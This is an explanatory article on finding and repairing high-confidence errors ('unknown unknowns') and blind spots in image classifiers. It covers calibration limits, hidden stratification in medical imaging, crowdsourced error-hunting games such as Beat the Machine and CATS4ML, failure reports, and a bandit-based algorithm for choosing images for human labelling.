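# Finding and Repairing the Unknown Unknowns of Image Classifiers with Human Help

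## Confident errors and why a model's own scores miss them

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network, or some other adjustable formula, until its outputs match the labels. Then they measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training pictures, so whatever is missing from one tends to be missing from the other.

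A modern classifier first converts a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Similar pictures have embeddings that lie close together. Any suitable network can supply an embedding, but the one that the classifier under study computes while producing its own answer is called its learned representation. The classifier uses this list to compute a raw score for every label, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The label with the highest rescaled score is the prediction, and that score is the confidence score.

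People often use a deployed classifier's confidence score to judge how far to trust each answer. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) gives this habit as the reason confident mistakes matter. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) divide a model's errors by confidence. A known unknown is an input that the model labels wrongly with low confidence, so the score serves as a warning, while an unknown unknown is one that it labels wrongly with high confidence. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) illustrate the practical difference with a photo that may or may not show a cat. A person checks the photo only if the model's confidence is low.

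The investigator chooses how high a score must be to count as confident. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 0.65 in their experiments, which is low, because even a model whose scores matched its accuracy perfectly would be wrong on about a third of the pictures it scored at 0.65.

### The white dog

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Nose shape, whiskers and eyes would help to tell the animals apart, but colour separates them perfectly in these pictures, so training does not penalise a model for relying on colour alone. Such a model will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. They also built this example from 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, keeping only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half.

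Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose that the classifier describes a picture by two features. Colour runs from −1 (black) to +1 (white or brown), and shape from −1 (dog-like) to +1 (cat-like). Suppose that training has settled on the rule

cat score = 4 · colour + 1 · shape

and that the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of "cat". Below one half, the classifier answers "dog", and its confidence is one minus that probability.

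| Picture (invented values) | Colour | Shape | Cat score | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | +1 | +1 | 5 | cat | 0.99 |
| Black dog | −1 | −1 | −5 | dog | 0.99 |
| White dog | +1 | −1 | 3 | cat (wrong) | 0.95 |
| Black cat | −1 | +1 | −3 | dog (wrong) | 0.95 |
| Grey dog | +0.3 | −1 | 0.2 | cat (wrong) | 0.55 |

This classifier makes no mistakes on the training pictures or on any test set from the same source. But it labels the white dog a cat, because colour adds 4 to the weighted sum and shape subtracts only 1, leaving 3. The confidence score measures only how far that sum is from the dividing line at zero. If the weights are wrong, the score is wrong too, so it cannot reveal the error.

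### Why the usual checks look in the wrong place

A developer who can pay for a few more labels would normally buy them for the pictures the model is least confident about. This is called uncertainty sampling, and Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, point out that many other strategies in active learning, the study of which examples to label, work in much the same way. It is sensible for refining a model near its dividing line. In the invented example, it would send the grey dog to a person at once and leave the white dog near the back of the queue. If in-between cases like the grey dog exist and someone retrains the model with enough of them labelled, the model may put less weight on colour and so classify the white dogs correctly too.

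Checking cases at random avoids this bias, but people must check a very large number of them to find a rare error. Attenberg and colleagues give an example with web pages, and the same arithmetic applies to images. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier errs on 5% of each class. (Their text prints a "95% error rate", which must mean 95% accuracy, because they call the classifier relatively accurate and their totals work only with a 5% error rate.) A random page then has a 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 chance, or one in 20,000, of being hate speech that the classifier missed. Someone who reads 20,000 pages to find one such miss will also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged by mistake.

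One miss is seldom enough to show a pattern. If a recognisable kind of hate speech made up a tenth of all misses, finding ten examples of it would mean reading about two million pages, and reliable labelling often needs more than one reader per page. Such errors also don't surface by themselves. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which a customer eventually complains about, with a misjudged web page, which the firm may never hear about.

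Researchers looking for these errors get true labels from an oracle, in practice one or more people who can answer only a limited number of questions. They search only the items that the model assigns to the critical class, the label whose false positives are serious. For Lakkaraju and colleagues' animals this is "cat", and for the web pages it would be "harmless". This restriction barely narrows the search for the web pages, since about 95% of them get that label.

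### Where confident errors come from

The white dog is a case of biased collection, because the pictures came from a part of the world where colour and species happened to go together. A missing class can cause similar errors. A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" has to give a fox one of them, and since the two scores must add up to 1, the fox can easily get a high score. Conditions also change after training. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention differences in time and place and small shifts in what the task means. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, study real examples, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue slides and eye photographs from other countries' equipment. Aroyo and Paritosh partly blame evaluation, because nobody sees the weakness if the evaluation set is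 missing the same kind of example.

Labels can also be too coarse to show a subgroup that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and call for different treatment. If no label separates them, the larger subgroups dominate the average score, which hides poor performance on a small one.

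Their hip-fracture example shows the size of the effect in a very good model, which detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall. After a radiologist labelled the fractures by type, the detection rate was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. The performance gap is the difference between accuracy on all images of a class and accuracy on a described group within it, here about 7 percentage points for cervical fractures and 8 for subtle ones. These rates imply that roughly seven of the twelve or so missed fractures were cervical. These counts are small, though the paper reports that both differences were statistically significant.

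The errors on collapsed lungs are more worrying because the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a network already trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist looked through its mistakes. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated.

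Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied the same collection with simple classifiers trained on top of MedCLIP, a newer network that learned from medical images and text. The difference was much smaller, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without, and the classifier was overconfident on both groups. The comparison is not very reliable, because another model labeled the drains for patients without a collapsed lung. The researchers checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were labeled "no drain".

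The problem also occurs beyond chest drains. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that mammogram classifiers were more likely to miss abnormalities that appear as architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. That feature was known in advance, but according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the groups on which medical models fail often do not correspond to the patient and scan data available to developers.

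Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trace hidden stratification to rare subgroups, unreliable labels within a subgroup, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations such as the drain. A misleading correlation and a gap in the training data are enough to cause the white dog error.

### Calibration does not settle the matter

An obvious reply is to fix the scores. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Investigators sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, with larger bins counting for more:

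calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. The commonest repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 would bring the invented white dog down from 0.95 to 0.82. It would still be a "cat", and it would still rank well above the grey dog.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong on up to one in twenty of its predictions with confidence above 0.95. If it labels 10,000 pictures at confidence 0.97, about 300 of the labels will be wrong, and because all 10,000 have the same score, the scores can't be used to find the errors.

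Calibration error doesn't show whether confident errors are scattered or concentrated. In another invented example, a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all at confidence 0.90, and 900 are right, so the calibration error is zero. Suppose 50 of the pictures show white dogs and the classifier gets only 10 of those right. It is then right on 93.7% of the other 950, slightly more than a confidence of 0.90 implies, and this small surplus cancels a 70-point overconfidence on the white dogs. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) demonstrates the same cancellation on 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters. The model is overconfident on one cluster, underconfident on another and accurate on the third, yet the overall calibration diagram looks nearly perfect. The paper's tests on real data used language models, so for image classifiers it shows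 only that such cancellation is possible.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that calibration is a guarantee only on average over the whole population. Multicalibration, a stricter condition, also requires calibration within each of many subgroups. But someone has to specify those subgroups first, and for an unknown unknown, nobody knows which subgroup to specify.

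In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used models to predict 25 conditions from chest X-rays and intensive-care records, and passed the least certain cases to a doctor. For their main model, this lowered the average AUC on the remaining cases from 0.739 to 0.705, when it should have raised it. The model was badly overconfident on the rarer conditions, although its overall calibration error looked small. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the AUC to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall calibration error, so a team that looked only at that error would have rejected the better model.

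### How confident are current models when they are wrong?

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) ran the closest large-scale test of the white-dog situation. They trained classifiers on broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", while withholding many of the subtypes, and then tested on the withheld ones. The broad labels still applied to these subtypes, and the pictures looked ordinary. In the largest setup, with 25 categories drawn from the ImageNet collection, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across all networks, accuracy dropped by 29 to 40 points on most datasets and by 7 to 13 points on a densely sampled collection of wildlife photographs. Confidence dropped by 2 to 16 points.

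Confidence fell much less when a picture showed an unfamiliar version of a familiar thing than when the picture was damaged. Su and colleagues added blur, noise and similar damage to familiar pictures until accuracy dropped by as much as it had on new subtypes. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average for the damaged pictures, against 9.9 for the new subtypes. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on familiar ImageNet subtypes to 1.4 points but left it at 17.8 on new ones. Flagging low-confidence pictures hardly helped either. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pictures caught 6% to 16% of pictures of new subtypes, depending on the dataset.

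Their results suggest that the danger is greatest in categories with few subtypes in training, where overconfidence was worst, and in networks trained from scratch. "Dog", with 117 subtypes, stayed well calibrated. The main experiments trained networks from scratch, but most people no longer build classifiers that way. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet cut the extra calibration error on new subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

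Other work also finds that newer networks are not uniformly overconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that classifiers adapted from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, under both familiar and changed conditions. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer networks tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Recalibration fixed this, but it could make the scores worse under severe image corruption, and the findings did not carry over reliably to medical images. All of these results are averages over whole datasets, so a white-dog problem would not show up in them.

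Models that answer questions about pictures in free text can be far worse. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 questions. Its confidence was about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. This evidence is weaker because the scoring was lenient and the confidence figure, which comes from the probabilities of the generated words, partly reflects how fluent the answer is. Even so, confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers can't be used to find the errors.

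### Two definitions of the target

Research on these failures uses two definitions, one for single inputs and one for groups. An unknown unknown is a single input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. A slice is a subset of a dataset, usually one that an algorithm proposes, and slice discovery is the automatic search for coherent slices with high error when nobody has labelled the groups beforehand. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes the aim this way, with no condition on confidence. A proposed slice is a blind spot if it really is a coherent group on which the model does much worse than on the rest of the data.

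White dogs fit the definitions of both a blind spot and unknown unknowns. If a classifier gets grey dogs wrong half the time with a confidence of only 0.55, they form a blind spot, but none of those errors are unknown unknowns. A single cat in an odd pose, labelled "dog" at 0.99, is an unknown unknown but not part of a blind spot. The chest-drain result of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is strictly about a blind spot, because they measured how well the model did on patients without drains but did not report how confident it was when it missed them.

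Both lines of work assume that unknown unknowns follow patterns. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect those that stem from biased training data to be systematic, meaning that they recur across inputs that share a describable property rather than appearing at random. If so, finding one misclassified white dog can help find others, and a person can describe the pattern in words. "The model fails on dogs with white coats" is then a hypothesis, a description of a group on which someone believes the model underperforms, and new pictures of white dogs can show whether it is true.

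## Asking people to find images the model gets wrong

A model trained only on black dogs gives no sign that it will misclassify white dogs, but a person who knows dogs may think to test it on one. Attenberg and colleagues used this advantage in Beat the Machine, a game that paid players to find inputs a classifier gets wrong. They described it in 2011 and again in a longer journal article in 2015. The game used web pages rather than images. One classifier detected hate speech and another detected adult content, to keep advertisements off such pages. Later projects applied the same idea to photographs and ran into some of the same problems.

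### Four versions of Beat the Machine

In the first version, players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of pages that they expected the classifier to misjudge. They earned one cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier did misjudge. Trusted judges, who were student interns in the experiments, served as the oracle. Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, and until it was done the players couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

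The second version ran the classifier immediately and showed the player its answer. A player who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash if a judge sided with the player. Players no longer had to wait, but the incentives were still wrong. The firm wanted hate speech that the classifier had missed, but players mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hate speech, because these are far more common. Some players also cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong, hoping a judge would agree.

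Attenberg and colleagues then split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier labelled harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it labelled offensive. Players found this easier to understand, and the system could reject many useless submissions without a judge. In the first task, for example, it could reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled as hate speech, because that page could not be a miss. A judge was still needed to catch players who submitted a harmless page and claimed that it was hateful.

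In earlier versions, every error earned the same bonus, so players had no reason to prefer errors that the classifier made with high confidence. The fourth version tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence, such as a real hate-speech page that it scored at 60%.

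For comparison, inspectors checked a stratified sample. Attenberg and colleagues divided the range of scores into equal-width bins and drew the same number of pages at random from each. This method finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more pages whose classification is uncertain.

| Classifier | Errors among inspected pages (stratified sample) | Errors among players' submissions |
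|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence. These errors made up roughly one in fifteen submissions. By contrast, most of the errors in the stratified sample had scores close to the decision threshold.

The inspectors' column counts every page they opened, while the players' column leaves out any pages they dropped after seeing that the classifier had got them right. The table shows that a judge finds more errors in the same time by checking players' submissions, but not that players found errors with less work overall. The firm paid only for submissions, so the players' fruitless searching cost it nothing. The difference in severity is better evidence for the game. An investigator could raise the sample's error count by drawing more low-confidence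 pages, but Attenberg and colleagues point out that this would turn up even fewer unknown unknowns.

### Were the errors patterns or oddities?

Players who are paid to find strange cases might find only isolated oddities, in which case learning from some of them would not help with the others. To check this, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of the pages that the old one had misclassified and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different parts held out. The new classifier did well, and better than one trained in the same way on pages from the stratified sample. Each did poorly on the other's pages, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error.

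This is fair evidence that the players found systematic errors, though the way they searched may have contributed to the result. The bonus did not depend on novelty, so a player who found one kind of page that the classifier got wrong had good reason to submit more like it. Offensive and harmless pages also came from separate tasks, and players may have looked for them in different places, which would make the two easier to tell apart. A group of similar pages that the classifier gets wrong is still a blind spot, but the test can't measure how much of the classifier's ordinary traffic falls into it.

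### Giving the searchers a lead

Beat the Machine left players to their own hunches. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave them a hint about how the model behaves, a method that also appears in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*. An algorithm of the kind that builds decision trees first looks for short if-then rules that separate the items the model confidently assigns to the critical class from everything else. If the critical class is "positive film review", one rule might be

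contains "best" AND does not contain "bad" → positive

No item falls under two rules. A worker then sees a rule and a real review that fits it and that the model confidently labels positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it, and it counts as an unknown unknown found in the existing data. If the label is right, the worker tries to rewrite the review so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, as in "The best part was the closing credits." A worker who can't do this rejects the item.

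A rewritten review counts only if the model confidently calls it positive, because the rules merely approximate the model. Vandenhof and Law score each query as

utility = d − c

where d is 1 if the query produced an unknown unknown and 0 if it did not, and c is a fixed cost for whichever action the worker took. A multi-armed bandit algorithm, which balances options that have paid off against options it has seldom tried, picks the next rule. For each rule it tracks how often workers give up, and it estimates two chances: that an existing item is already an unknown unknown, and that a rewritten one will fool the model.

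Vandenhof and Law ran the method on Mechanical Turk with 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 food reviews and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. The model was simple and weighed which words occur in a text. To make sure it had unknown unknowns, they grouped the training texts by similarity and removed one group. Total utility was 67.5% higher for film reviews, 32.1% higher for food reviews and 68.5% higher for text messages than with the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which only chooses among existing items.

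The rules helped a great deal on the food reviews and the text messages, but not on the film reviews, where they were accurate only 60.7% of the time. Inaccurate rules therefore seem to help little. Picking rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit. Existing and rewritten items each accounted for a substantial share of the discoveries. The experimenters had created all these blind spots by removing a whole group of similar texts, and natural blind spots may be less tidy.

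For the cats and dogs, a rule like "white → cat" would prompt almost anyone to think of a white dog. But such rules need features that people can read. The words in a review serve as these features, while a photograph has none until someone or something records that the animal is white. Vandenhof and Law left other kinds of data to future work.

Liu and colleagues (2020) use the human hint later in the process, after the first errors have turned up. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes their method, Patterned Beat the Machine. Workers label the pattern in unknown unknowns that they or others have found. Those labels train a second model, the expansion classifier, which searches an unlabelled collection for more cases. In the dog example, workers might notice that several of the errors are photographs of white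 dogs. The expansion classifier would then pick out white dogs from a large set of photographs so that someone could check how the original model labels them.

CrowdML's *Non-expert Annotation for Expert Content* describes a similar project that used pictures of dogs and cats. Workers looked through the pictures that a rough classifier had misclassified and named what they had in common, such as white fluffy dogs. The project collected the patterns that several workers agreed on.

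This division of labour works well because people can name a pattern quickly but are slow to go through a hundred thousand pictures. It requires a working classifier for whatever pattern they name, which Liu and colleagues note is often hard to get. It is easy enough to get one for "white dog", but not for "a person with clear glasses looking sideways", an example from Cabrera and colleagues. An expansion classifier trained on a few fluffy white dogs may also miss short-haired ones.

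### A public hunt through nine million photographs

Google researchers extended the search to images in early 2021 with a public contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). It used Open Images, about nine million photographs labeled by a machine. Participants looked through pictures with any of 23 labels, including "bird", "muffin", "funeral" and "nurse", and submitted image-label pairs that they thought a classifier would get wrong. A pair earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models, and the reward was a place on a public leaderboard.

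Aroyo and Paritosh wanted photographs that people can interpret reliably and that nobody had altered to fool a network, because ordinary pictures show more about how a model will fail in daily use. Participants did not have to make or alter any pictures.

*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) reports that ten people took part, eight of them from universities. They sent in more than 14,000 image-label pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and unique. The organisers then checked the pairs far more thoroughly than a paying firm normally would. They had 41 raters in the United States, India and Canada judge whether each label applied, with 19 ratings per pair, and ran six of Google's own image classifiers on the pairs.

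A second group of 56 raters looked at 8,326 pairs on which the first group had disagreed among themselves or at least one classifier had disagreed with the majority. These raters saw a machine answer and said whether it was right. If it wasn't, they chose a reason from a list, such as too much reliance on the background, an artistic depiction or a resemblance in shape to something else. People and classifiers presumably largely agreed on the 2,342 pairs left out, which would mean that the participants had guessed wrong about 22% of the time.

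Parrish and colleagues combined the ratings and counted a pair as clear only if a large majority agreed. The table gives the total and five of the 23 labels.

| Label | Pairs | Label clearly applies | Label clearly does not apply | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 labels | 10,668 | 4,300 | 2,264 | 4,104 |
| Bird | 2,781 | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 |
| Canoe | 933 | 63 | 488 | 382 |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 108 | 702 | 67 |
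| Muffin | 539 | 19 | 428 | 92 |
| Coach | 215 | 9 | 19 | 187 |

Chopsticks and muffins stand out because raters clearly rejected the label on about four-fifths of those pairs. This looks more like a recurring confusion than scattered mistakes, although the choices of ten people also shaped the counts. A pair in the "clearly applies" column can also be an error, for example if a classifier failed to recognise an obvious bird. The table does not separate high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones, so it does not show how many are unknown unknowns.

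Most surprisingly, the last column shows that people reached no clear verdict on 38% of the pairs, even with 19 or more ratings for each. Beat the Machine had assumed that a person could settle the true label by looking, but the labels of these photographs were often in dispute. Some of this comes from the contest's design, since people who look for pictures that might fool a machine will naturally find odd and borderline ones. Parrish and colleagues trace the ambiguity to how a picture depicts the thing, differences between raters, and the wording of the task. When a person and a model disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong, and a contest that paid on a single judge's word would have rewarded many doubtful finds.

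In *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, the organisers also draw a list of failure modes from the submissions and present a "black-swan" test set, meant to contain the kind of difficult image that ordinary test sets lack (Paritosh, 2021).

### Asking why the model failed

Once people have found images that a model gets wrong, someone still has to work out what the images have in common. Cabrera and colleagues asked the crowd to help with this too. They collected failure reports, sentences in which a person describes how or why a model failed on one input. The idea comes from software bug reports, where one report can be enough to locate a fault, but a single misclassified image may be a fluke.

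Their main test case was a classifier that detects eyeglasses. They trained it on CelebA, more than 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and the classifier was over 99% accurate. They paid Mechanical Turk workers one dollar each to look at three photographs it had got wrong and write down why they thought it had failed, which took about five minutes. They collected 163 reports. The researchers already had the failing photographs, so the experiment tested how well people explain errors, not how well they find them. In a deployed product, users would come across the errors themselves and report them.

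Deblinder, the software that Cabrera and colleagues built for reading the reports, pulls out common phrases and maps them so that related words, such as "frames" and "rims", sit close together. A developer browses the map, gathers reports that seem to belong together and names the group, which then serves as a hypothesis. The developer can test it by finding new photographs that fit the description, for instance through a built-in search of the photo site Flickr, and checking how often the model gets them right. Another test is to edit a photograph, perhaps by darkening a pair of clear frames, and see whether the model's answer changes.

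These tests are necessary because the reports cover only failures. Many workers may blame clear frames even though the model classifies most images of clear frames correctly. The workers' reasons are also guesses. The people with clear frames might all have been wearing them low on the nose, and that could have caused the errors.

Ten practitioners, eight doctoral students and two software developers, tried Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. All had at least three years' experience in machine learning. Seven hypothesized that the model fails on thin, clear or missing rims, five named dark or tinted lenses, and four named covered eyes. Another five hypotheses, such as eyebrows that the model mistakes for frames, came from one or two people each. Since all ten read the same 163 reports, their agreement shows that the map helps people find the most common complaints, but it doesn't independently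 confirm that the complaints are right. Three participants were unsure how specific a hypothesis should be, for example whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face".

Cabrera and colleagues got better evidence from a retraining experiment. They took training sets of various sizes from CelebA and added either 673 web photographs of the suspected kinds, 644 web photographs of people with and without glasses in general, or 600 more pictures from CelebA. They measured the F1 score, which penalizes both missed glasses and false alarms. Adding the suspected kinds gave the best score at almost every size, although the advantage shrank as the training sets grew to tens of thousands of pictures. The practitioners' hypotheses, taken together, therefore pointed to something the training data lacked, but the experiment does not show which of them were correct. Part of the gain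 probably came from using a different source, since general web photographs also beat extra CelebA pictures.

They also collected 55 reports on a model that writes captions for pictures of animals, this time asking how it had failed. The word "frisbee" came up often because the model described many standing dogs as holding one, whether or not there was one in the picture. Captions suit this kind of report because anyone can see the mistake. The practitioners thought financial data, for example, would not work well, and X-rays would need reports from radiologists.

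### Making a failing image or choosing one

Contradict the Machine depends on rewriting, and a worker can reverse the meaning of a review by changing a few words. But turning a white cat in a photograph into a white dog takes skill with an image editor, so the approach would not carry over well to image classifiers if people had to make the failing images by hand. Image generators have since made such images much easier to produce, though someone still has to check that the generated picture shows a dog and looks like a photograph.

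But people can find failing images without making any. The players of Beat the Machine found existing web pages, and the ten CATS4ML participants picked out more than 10,000 existing photographs. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes filtering large collections as one of the oldest uses of an online crowd, provided that people without special knowledge can recognise what they are looking for. They can recognise a white dog, but searching for subtle hip fractures would take radiologists, who are few and expensive.

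The objection therefore fails for everyday objects, but people can only choose a picture the model gets wrong if the collection contains one and they have some way to find it. CATS4ML participants worked from pictures that a machine had already given one of the 23 labels, so they could not choose a bird photograph that had none of those labels. If the model's own dataset has no white dogs, searching it won't find one, which is one reason Cabrera and colleagues send developers to Flickr instead. However, a text search like theirs requires someone to have already thought of white dogs.

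### What a search cannot measure

Estimating a model's error rate requires a sample in which every image has a known chance of selection. Searchers choose what to submit, so their success rate depends on their skill and persistence as well as the model's weakness. If one classifier is wrong on 1% of its inputs and another on 5%, good players might reach 27% errors among their submissions against either, by withholding any they doubt will fool the model. With a stratified sample, an investigator can estimate the overall error rate by weighting the rate in each bin by the share of all inputs that falls there. But Attenberg and colleagues warn that with a capable model it may take millions of confident predictions to find a single miss, the problem that led to Beat the Machine. They see a place for both stratified sampling and human search.

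A search also cannot show that nothing is left to find. When submissions stop, the model may have few blind spots left, or the players may have run out of ideas, or the remaining errors may take too long to find for 50 cents. In CATS4ML, 3,015 of the 13,683 valid pairs were repeats. Such overlap between searchers could be used to estimate how many errors remain, much as biologists estimate the fish in a lake from how many tagged ones they catch again, but only if every error were about equally easy to find. People who share a hunch will keep finding the same photographs, and the overlap would be the same if there were a whole kind of failing picture that none of them had thought to look for.

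## Choosing which images people should label

People can also help without having a hunch of their own. An algorithm picks pictures from an existing collection, a person gives each one its true label, and the algorithm uses the answers to choose the next picture. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed the first algorithm of this kind, which Vandenhof and Law later used as the baseline for their rule-based game. Labeling is easier for people than any of the games, since they only need to recognize what a picture shows, such as a cat or a dog. The harder task is choosing the pictures, because the algorithm can show people only a limited number.

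### The query problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box. The investigator can give it a picture and get a label and a confidence score, but cannot see its internal workings or training data. Hospitals and courts often have only this kind of access to the models they use.

The investigator chooses a critical class c and a confidence threshold, runs the classifier on a collection of unlabelled pictures, and keeps the N pictures that it assigns to c with a confidence above the threshold. Each of these is either correct or an unknown unknown. The oracle will give the true label of at most B of them, and each answer has a utility:

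u(x) = (1 if the true label of x is not c, otherwise 0) − γ · cost(x)

The cost and its weight, γ, both lie between 0 and 1. For photographs, Lakkaraju and colleagues set every cost to 1 and γ to 0.2, so an unknown unknown earned 0.8 and a correctly labelled picture lost 0.2. For text, longer passages had higher costs. The task is to choose a sequence of B items with the largest total utility. With equal costs, a search that uses its whole budget and finds F errors scores F − 0.2B, so the best search is the one that finds the most errors.

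An algorithm can find the classifier's errors better than random selection only if the errors form clusters and the features available to the search separate those clusters from the images the classifier gets right. These features need not be the classifier's own, but features that leave out colour, for example, won't help find white dogs.

### Dividing the pictures into describable groups

The first step, descriptive space partitioning, sorts the N pictures into groups. A standard data-mining algorithm searches for combinations of features that often occur together, which gives a long list of candidate patterns. Each pattern is a set of conditions, such as "white patch present and black patch absent", and covers every picture that meets all of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues compute five quantities for each pattern.

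| Term | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | Distance in features from the covered pictures to their own average | small |
| g₂ | Distance in features from the covered pictures to the averages of the other patterns | large |
| g₃ | Difference between the covered pictures' confidence scores and their own average score | small |
| g₄ | Difference between the covered pictures' confidence scores and the average scores of the other patterns | large |
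| g₅ | Number of conditions in the pattern | small |

These add up to one weight per pattern:

g = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

The aim is to choose patterns that together cover every picture at the lowest total weight. The λs set the balance between the terms, and Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned them on 5% of the test pictures that the classifier had assigned to the critical class. Confidence matters because a classifier probably treats two pictures alike if they have similar features and similar confidence scores, so if one is an error, the other may well be too. Short patterns make the groups easy for a person to understand.

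This problem is called weighted set cover. It is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to find the best answer in every case, so the method uses a greedy shortcut. It repeatedly picks the pattern with the highest ratio of newly covered pictures to weight. Suppose pattern A covers six pictures at weight 2 and pattern B covers four at weight 1. The method picks B first because B's ratio is 4 and A's is 3. If three of A's pictures are also among B's, A now adds only three new pictures and its ratio drops to 1.5, so another pattern may be picked before it. The process ends when every picture has a group. A picture that meets several chosen patterns joins the group whose average is nearest.

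The total weight of the greedy answer is at most about ln N times that of the best one, where N is the number of pictures. For 5,000 pictures, that is a factor of about 8.5, so the guarantee is loose. It also requires every weight to be positive, and some may not be, because the formula subtracts two of its terms.

### Deciding which group to try next

The groups are still mixtures, and nobody knows in advance which ones are rich in errors. The second step uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them. It draws one random picture from each group to begin with. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest value of

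average utility so far + √(2 · log(n_all) / n)

where n is the number of draws from the group, with older draws counting for less, and n_all is the sum of n over all groups. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a group that the search has hardly touched, so a group with one unlucky draw gets another chance.

Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that an option's average reward stays the same, but a group of pictures shrinks as people label it, because nobody needs to label the same picture twice. A known variant, discounted UCB, handles changing rewards by multiplying each past reward by a constant less than 1, once for every step since. Someone has to choose that constant, and old rewards count for less over time even if nobody has drawn from the group. Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the constant with a factor that changes only when the group shrinks.

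Suppose a group starts with N pictures. The search sees a reward when it has drawn m pictures from the group, and weighs that reward later, when it has drawn M. At the first moment N − m pictures are left, and at the second N − M. The paper's formula divides the later number by the earlier one:

discount = (N − M) / (N − m)

For a group of 20 pictures, a reward seen after 2 draws and weighed after 8 draws in total gets a factor of 12/18, or about 0.67. If nobody draws from the group in between, the factor is 1. The sentence beside the formula inverts the ratio, which would give 18/12 = 1.5 and make old rewards count for more than new ones. The formula must be correct, because the factor is meant as a discount and the paper describes it as falling with each draw.

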